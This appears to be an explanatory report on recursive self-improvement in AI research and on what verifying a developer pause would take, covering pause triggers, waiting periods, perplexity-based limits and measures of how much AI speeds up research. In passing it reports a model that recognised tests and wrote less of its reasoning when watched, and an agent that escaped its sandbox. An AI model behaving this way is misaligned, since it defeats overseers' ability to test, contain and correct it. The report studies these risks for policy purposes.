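# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: what would need to be verified before a developer could credibly pause

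## What recursive self-improvement is, and why a pause has to be verified

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their own successors. In its full form, an AI system would design, build and train its successor without human involvement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable models, claims to have reached that point, but both report that AI does a growing share of their research and engineering. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. A pause here means a halt to specified AI development work, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Pacing is a milder alternative in which developers keep working but slow the rate of capability gains.

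### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together predict what comes next in a piece of text. In pretraining, the developer feeds trillions of words of text and code through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the predictions slightly better. The run takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips working together. Developers measure a run's compute, the amount of processing it uses, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

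Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but little ability to complete long tasks. Reinforcement learning supplies much of that ability. The developer sets tasks whose results a grader can score, such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever the better attempts had in common. The chips spend much of their time running the model to produce these attempts, so from outside the building this stage looks more like serving customers than pretraining does.

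The next step is evaluation, some of it during training and some before release. It now covers a wide range of behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's flagship models, describes tests of whether users can talk the model out of its rules, whether it obeys restrictions, whether it deceives people in coding work, and whether a monitor can follow its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both outside OpenAI, did part of the testing.

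Developers also run smaller experiments on data, training methods and network design to decide what goes into the next training run. This research produces algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If a pause stopped only the big training runs, this research would continue, and a developer could end the pause with better methods than it had at the start.

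AI has entered these jobs unevenly. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* considers the specialists a laboratory employs, from theorists and coders to the engineers who scale up toy models and the staff who hunt for training data. A coder may soon do the whole job without typing any code, while an AI that can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers looks further off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models to users.

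*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, divides the work of AI development into engineering and research. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which by then wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, can work out by itself how to solve an underspecified engineering problem. In research, Claude can match or outdo skilled people at running an experiment that somebody else has specified, but it falls well short of them in choosing goals. Anthropic compares this to a career in which Claude has reached the second of three stages: a junior employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

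### Three conditions that go by one name

In the first condition, AI is an assistant. A person picks the problem, does most of the work and gives parts of it to a model, as Anthropic's staff did when they pasted snippets from early chatbots. AI has helped to build AI in this way for years. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says companies have long used models to speed up the mathematics their chips perform and to write code for filtering data. He calls self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities" and objects to treating it as either on or off.

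The second condition is one of compounding gains with humans setting the direction. AI systems do most of the engineering and run most of the experiments, while people choose what to pursue and judge what comes back. Each better model speeds up work on the next, but the human part puts a ceiling on the total. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the ceiling. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by

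1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If, for example, AI did 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the overall speedup would be at most five times, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. Anthropic says it has already run into this problem, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was producing far more code.

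The third condition is full recursive self-improvement, in which humans no longer do any of the work and so no longer limit its pace. Anthropic expects the pace would then depend on the supply of compute and how fast the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. The company is least certain about what would happen to alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend. It worries that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood.

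An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how near the second condition can come to the third. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Results were scored on a scale from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and few research questions can be scored so clearly. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

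Developers today report the second condition in an early and patchy form. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, and that AI assistance was probably the main cause. OpenAI describes humans as still "a core part of the AI research loop" and says its reporting does not signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. However, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on OpenAI's own risk scale, according to the OpenAI document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The evidence for Google is thinner. therandomarchivist's *2027*, a personal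 blog, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

Anthropic and OpenAI use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In June Anthropic used it for the end point, a system that develops its successor autonomously, while OpenAI uses it for the whole process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI. A promise to refrain from recursive self-improvement would forbid nothing that Anthropic does now under Anthropic's definition, but a good part of OpenAI's daily work under OpenAI's. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, raises the worry that fear of the end point will produce rules against the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI. It also supports laws, worldwide, to keep humans in actual control of AI development. So there is some agreement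 about the end point, but it is harder to draw a line short of it that an outsider could check.

### From Good's conjecture to the warnings of 2026

*RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence in an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea in the 2000s and 2010s. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to make the pause verifiable. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this proposal was premature, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world and nobody could have learned much from them during the pause. OpenAI described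 recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous in a December 2025 post, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60% in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's June statement followed, and by September Amodei was writing that self-improvement had begun across the industry and that developers must slow down. However, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants one as soon as possible.

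### What Anthropic says a credible pause requires

The June statement, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, is the fullest account a developer has given of the terms on which it might stop. It says the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. Anthropic "expects" that it would slow or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too, and if systems existed to verify that they had really done so and that no bad actor could use the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. This is not a binding promise, and those verification systems do not yet exist.

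Anthropic's first requirement is that several well-resourced developers, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions. If one company halts at a given capability and another halts two months of progress later, the pause gives the second company the lead. Each party must also be able to verify that the others have stopped. The agreement has to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Otherwise, any party can claim that the time to pause has not come, or surprise the others by declaring the danger over, and a dispute over ambiguous evidence can end the arrangement.

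Anthropic does not name the countries, and Goldstein (2026) points out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the word "China" never appears in its analysis. Goldstein considers China's participation both indispensable and unlikely. Others doubt the offer itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that a slowdown was "literally impossible" in any case (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Verification would make motives matter less, because a party that can check its rivals does not need to trust them, but it would not settle whether Anthropic's call is genuine.

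Anthropic distinguishes detection, which means noticing that a prohibited activity is taking place, from the more demanding standard of verification, which means giving the other parties enough evidence to be confident that a commitment is being kept. Finding no violation is reassuring only if the method would very probably have found one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that a rival is cheating, and has a detector that catches half of all cheats and never raises a false alarm. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of cheating falls only to about one in nine, which is hardly low enough to justify leaving the developer's own chips idle. If the detector caught 95% of cheats, the chance would fall to about one in eighty.

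Anthropic argues that even the lower standard is much harder to meet for AI than for other technologies. It draws a comparison with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could count missiles, but a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and its inputs are general-purpose, since the chips that train a model can also serve customers. The temptation to cheat is also larger, because anyone who secretly continues while the others pause could take the lead. Building the equipment and trust behind the nuclear regimes took decades, which Anthropic thinks is longer than anyone now has.

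The claim about concealment needs some qualification, because a data centre big enough for frontier pretraining is hard to hide, given its size and electricity supply. But outsiders cannot see what work the chips inside are doing, and the smaller experiments that yield algorithmic progress don't need such a building. Goldstein argues that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the supply chain, including with physical verification devices. This monitoring would help establish where the chips are, but would provide much less information about how they are used.

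A company that pauses alone doesn't have to check its rivals, and Anthropic grants that any laboratory could do this immediately. But it thinks a solo pause would accomplish much less than a joint one, because the front-runner would change, the least cautious developers might catch up, and the wider deliberation that is missing now would still not happen.

When one company pauses alone, the public also has only the company's word for it. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the commentator's blog Tech Trenches, asked how anyone could confirm the delay when nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The company's share prospectus also mentioned a delay, and the blog concedes that a false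 statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. A rival deciding whether to stop as well would need stronger evidence than that.

A pause would need to be verified even if the developer acted in good faith. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If crossing that threshold had been the trigger for a pause, Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about whether the pause should have begun. The public could not have settled the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)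 discloses.

Anyone who has to verify a pause therefore faces a chain of questions, most of which depend on the answers before them:

1. Which work stops, what event starts the halt, and what ends it?
2. How many times faster do AI capabilities advance than they would if researchers had no AI help?
3. Does that speed-up feed itself, or do bottlenecks absorb it?
4. What must outsiders see inside a developer before they can confirm its answers?
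5. Has a developer that says it has stopped in fact stopped?
6. Where are the chips in other countries, and is any large group of them running an undeclared training run?
7. If a party attempts a breakout, resuming paused work to gain the lead, will the others learn of it early enough to respond?
8. What would states have to put in place before any of them could safely go first?

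## Deciding what a pause stops, what starts it and what ends it

Before anyone can check a pause, the parties have to agree on which work stops. People who want AI to slow down disagree widely about this, and a developer could comply with one proposal while violating another. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and halt advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, Common Dreams (2026) reports.

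### The work a pause could stop

The most obvious thing for a pause to stop is the large pretraining run. These runs are big and long enough that a checker with the power records and job logs of a developer's biggest data centres would have a fair chance of noticing one. Stopping them would delay the next jump in general ability, but developers could still apply reinforcement learning to models they had already pretrained and continue the small experiments that improve their methods. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run has this gap. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, by Amodei's own account, smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

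A ban on stronger pretraining in 2023 would probably have prevented little of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between the two models. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer.

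A pause could therefore cover reinforcement learning too. This would mainly slow gains in long tasks, coding and mathematics, while pretraining and research on methods could continue unless the pause also covered them. A pause on reinforcement learning is harder to check, because from outside the training looks much like serving customers. Unlike serving customers, though, training changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). A checker would need job records, plus a way to compare the weights over time and to confirm that the developer had disclosed every copy. Whether chips are idle does not reliably show whether training has paused. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an early design for joint pauses, passes on the advice that developers should plan in advance which other projects will use the computers a pause frees up.

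Another option is to let training continue but keep the newest model out of capability research, which is research aimed at making later models more capable. This targets the feedback from one model to the next. The developer could still sell the new model, use it for safety work, and do capability research with people and older models. A checker would need logs of which model each employee and each automated agent used, and for what purpose. Purpose would be difficult to verify. If an engineer uses the new model to write a data filter, the log will not show whether the filter makes the next model safer, more capable, or both. Alaga and Schuett have the same problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They list it both among the activities a developer should halt and among the ways to make the model safe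 during the halt.

A more drastic pause would stop all capability research, whether done by people or AI systems. This would target the source of algorithmic progress while letting developers keep selling and securing their existing models. But compliance would be hard to verify, because the evidence is scattered across thousands of small experiments and some of the work needs no computer. A checker would need records of every experiment and interviews with staff, and still could not rule out that someone had a good idea and kept it for later. Alaga and Schuett ask developers to stop publishing related research during a pause, but are less sure that developers should stop doing the research. A cap on a developer's compute for capability research would be easier to check than a ban, though it would also depend on separating capability work from safety work.

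Under a capability limit, developers could train, experiment and use AI in research as they liked until a model reached an agreed score. They could also make models below the limit cheaper and faster, and prepare for the limit to be raised. A checker would need a common test, and good evidence that the developer had submitted its strongest model and that the model had performed as well as it could. Testing would have to take place during training, because a model found to be over the limit after training could already be used or stolen.

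Pretraining is the easiest of these to check, but developers can most easily make progress without it. Capability research is the hardest to check and the hardest to make progress without. The two proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 focus on the use of new models and on capability limits, rather than on either one.

### Waiting periods

Amodei wants a US law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the law's five principles. Companies would assess risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators inside each company would have nearly the same access as employees. The law would impose a waiting period on self-improvement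 and block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to limits on compute, but gives no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, except in safety work. Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in capability research, though alignment and security work are exempt. Amodei presents this as an experiment and says the period may get longer.

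Suppose a new frontier model arrives every 90 days, and all capability research stops for *w* days until the new model becomes available for it. Each cycle then takes 90 + *w* days instead of 90, so a wait of 14 days slows progress by about 13%, 60 days by 40% and 90 days by 50%.

In practice research would not stop, because the previous model keeps working. Say it does research at a fraction *r* of the new model's speed. During the wait it completes *rw* days' worth of the work, and the cycle grows only to 90 + (1 − *r*)*w* days. The pace falls by

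(1 − *r*)*w* / (90 + (1 − *r*)*w*).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which gives a rough idea of *r*. If AI caused the whole increase, and the four models of that year contributed equally, each one made research about 1.19 times as fast as it was with the model before. Research with the previous model would then run at about 84% of its speed with the new one.

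| Waiting period | Cut in pace if all research waits | Cut if the previous model is half as fast | Cut if the previous model is 84% as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| 60 days | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 90 days | 50% | 33% | 14% |

Even the figures in the last column may be too high, because a developer can spend the wait on safety tests it would have run anyway, or on training a model whose design it has already settled. But the wait slows the developer more when the new model is a big improvement. If the previous model worked at only a tenth of the new one's speed, a 60-day wait would cut the pace by 38%.

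The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI passes beyond Anthropic's control six generations after self-improvement takes off, and grants that nothing happens during the waits. The six waits would then delay loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. If work continued during the waits with a previous model that is 84% as fast, the delay would be only about 13 days, though in a takeoff the jumps between models would presumably be larger and the delay closer to 84 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends the longer wait but will not adopt it until competitors do. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

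Anthropic's answer is that even a short wait is useful. Amodei argues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, that a limited delay stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor. He compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. If every model has to wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, at most 26 models in a row can build on one another in a year, however fast they work. A 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait allows four. The 14-day rule would therefore prevent AI systems from replacing themselves every few days. But it would still allow more than six times as many generations a year as in the illustration, and it would not limit how much better each one is. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI making a similar complaint about the longer version, that nothing in Amodei's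 plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

The wording of the rule matters as much as the length of the wait. If the clock starts when training ends, a developer could use a half-trained version of the model in its research beforehand. If the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could produce a series of models, each slightly better than the last. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work, which Tech Trenches objects to. A legal version would need to cover partly trained models, measure improvement against the last model that completed the wait, and let somebody outside the company rule on exemptions.

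Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, doubts that other parts of Amodei's plan can be enforced. He supports mandatory risk reports but does not see how anyone could specify one that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He says the big laboratories already test their models and bring in outside testers, but that this does not mean the tests constrain them. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, which would show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to pausing while others continue.

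### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people. These limits should rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure capability by perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

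Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, which means its predictions are as uncertain as guesses at a coin toss. Lower perplexity is better. For a fair measurement, the developer uses held-out text, which the model has not seen in training.

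Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a test set of OpenAI's internal code. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

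He has two main reasons for basing a limit on perplexity. New and surprising abilities have tended to appear as it falls, and it measures general progress regardless of how much of the research AI is doing. The second is an advantage for a pause because nobody would have to agree on how much of the progress was due to AI. Perplexity also reflects improvements in methods, which a cap on compute misses. For this reason, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes, speaking in a personal capacity, considers it a better basis for pacing than compute.

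Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity has weaknesses as a measure. It does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it does not register the drastic gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Perplexity must also have a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, smaller drops in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become more and more permissive.

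His remaining caveat, the most serious for a checker, is that developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are not directly comparable. They also cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, but the first model's tokens average four bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English) and the second's average five. The second model spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer tokens, so if the first scores 0.80, the second scores 1.00. That difference is almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematics.

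Developers can fix part of this. Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because OpenAI gave permission to use its data and both companies split text into tokens the same way. Suleyman suggests that developers should otherwise report bits per byte, which divides the total uncertainty by the length of the text in bytes and so removes the effect of token size. Laboratories would still need a shared test set. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's present figures because they come from private code.

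A binding limit would also give a developer near the threshold a reason to seek a higher (worse) perplexity score. Today developers want a low score, and the main way to cheat is to train on the test. A developer seeking a worse score could train on less of the kind of text in the test, or put its effort into reasoning, which perplexity does not measure. An outside evaluator would have to hold the test data, run the test on the actual weights, and also test what the finished system can do.

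Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he wants a law to set and enforce the thresholds, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories.

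### What starts a pause

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme is still a useful model, because it connects the start of a pause to its end. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related publications.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
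4. The developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safety measures, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

The scheme can rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor that they all hire, or law. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor offers the best balance of desirability and feasibility. A contract might violate antitrust law, and a party to it could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett don't define the danger threshold, the safety threshold or what makes two models "similar", and whether the scheme would work depends on those definitions.

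A failed test is an attractive trigger for a pause because the parties can define it in advance and it can come before any harm. Its weakness is that models have become better at recognising tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing in an essay described by Common Dreams that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

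A measured acceleration, such as AI doubling the pace of progress, is closer to the danger that a pause on self-improvement is supposed to address, and measuring it doesn't require predicting what a particular model might do. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* says that METR's report on Anthropic already prompted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to call for a pause. But the data belong to the developer and take weeks to examine, and Anthropic and METR have disagreed about whether models crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. To use acceleration as a trigger, a pause agreement would need to fix the method of measurement and name who applies it.

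Incidents are easier to recognise. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. An incident shows what a system does outside a test, but it comes late, and it may reveal more about a badly built sandbox than about the model. If reporting an escape halts a company's work for two months, developers will also have a reason to keep quiet, and they will classify some escapes as configuration errors.

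An agreement could let any one of these events start a pause, so the acceleration trigger could still start one even if a model passes its tests. This would lead to more false alarms, some of them deliberate. Alaga and Schuett warn that if several auditors can each start a pause, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger one to catch up.

A vague rule can do as much damage as a badly chosen trigger. Suppose a leading developer's model fails a hacking test, and the rule requires everyone to halt work on similar models. The leader stops, but its closest rival says that its own model is smaller and has a different design, and continues. Two months later the leader has lost its advantage by obeying the rule, and has a strong incentive to interpret the next failure as a pass. Amodei's trigger is even vaguer. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could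 not be built safely, and thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

### What ends it

The simplest end condition is a date, as in the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains why the organisers of a debate that year could not find anyone to argue for the idea. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so they could have observed the pause without losing any time. Chips would also have kept improving. If a developer's supply of compute grew by half during the pause, its next training run could be 50% larger, and progress would come in a sudden jump instead of gradually. A fixed pause gives alignment research more time, but does not guarantee that the research will succeed before the pause ends.

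A developer can instead pause until it is satisfied, which is how Anthropic's pretraining delay works. Tech Trenches complains that the company decides what "satisfied" means. This may be good enough for a company acting alone, but a rival could not rely on it, because the rival could not tell a justified restart from a breakout. The condition in the Sanders–Casar bill is more public, since anyone can see whether Congress has passed comprehensive rules. But Congress could pass rules before anyone has solved the technical problem, or fail to pass them for years afterward.

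A technical milestone would tie the end of the pause to the reason for it. Pachocki suggests that developers should stay below the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A usable version might require a monitor to catch a stated share of the hidden misbehaviour that an independent team plants in a model, without exceeding a stated rate of false alarms. Without such figures, the first developer to build any new monitor could declare the pause over.

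Alaga and Schuett suggest that the safety threshold for resuming work should be higher than the danger threshold for pausing it, and that a model may need to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This is sensible, because a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model to pass that test and change little else. In their voluntary version, each developer decides for itself when to resume, and Alaga and Schuett expect the others to resume before the one whose model failed. With a shared auditor, every developer waits for the auditor's permission.

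Some conditions for ending a pause already exist outside any pause agreement. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI, in its safety framework, says it might relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If a developer with such a clause joined a pause, one defector could free it from its obligations, and the other members might follow. An agreement would have to override such clauses, or specify how serious a violation must be, and who must confirm it, before anyone else may resume.

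A pause rule would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers then told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring a finding that the model was safe would have made OpenAI wait, but a rule requiring only that nobody had proved it dangerous would have allowed the release.

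## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Triggering a pause when AI has doubled the pace of research requires measuring that pace and estimating what it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, because no comparable frontier developer works without it. Developers instead publish substitutes, such as the share of code that AI writes, how much faster their staff feel they work, or how well a model does on a set task. Many of these show that AI saves time on particular tasks, but it is much harder to work out from them how many times faster AI capabilities are advancing because of AI.

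### Counting code

The following three figures for the share of code written by AI use different definitions. Anthropic can trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It considers this figure conservative because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that no person wrote either. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, according to Tom's Hardware.

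Even if companies all defined the share of code written by AI in the same way, it would not measure speed. If engineers used AI to produce the same code in the same time as they would have by hand, their company could still report 100%. The share also has little room left to rise, so it will hardly move even if research accelerates.

Code merged per engineer does at least count output. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then climbed to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, tries to work out how much more research the extra code represents. He uses a standard formula from economics:

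research output = (code written)^β × (other work done)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If AI helps only with code, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

This result hardly depends on whether code can replace other work. Suppose researchers produce eight times as much code. If code mostly can't replace other work, they would spend less of their time coding, so each hour of coding would have to yield about 23 times as much code, and research output would rise to 2.75 times its original level. If code can replace nearly all other work, they would code almost all day, each hour would yield only 4.2 times as much code, and output would rise to 3.07 times its original level.

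It matters much more whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's central estimate of that effect reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research to about twofold. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone have multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.5.

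Evidence from ordinary software suggests a much larger discount. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by researchers at MIT and Wharton of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Agents that edit code alongside the developer raised the number of lines by 741%, slightly more than the rise at Anthropic, but software releases rose by only 20%. Kwa's formula would give that result if coding were about 9% of the work instead of half. Releases are a crude measure too, since one can contain far more than another, and these developers were not doing frontier research. Still, the line count alone would have greatly overstated the increase in software reaching users.

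### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, as they would have without AI on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff with access to the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. Employees had given them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

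People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes METR's early-2025 trial, in which 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

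METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable. Some developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Finding people who will work without AI for a comparison gets harder as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who worked on something else while an agent was busy. It thinks the true speed-up is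 probably larger than the trial found.

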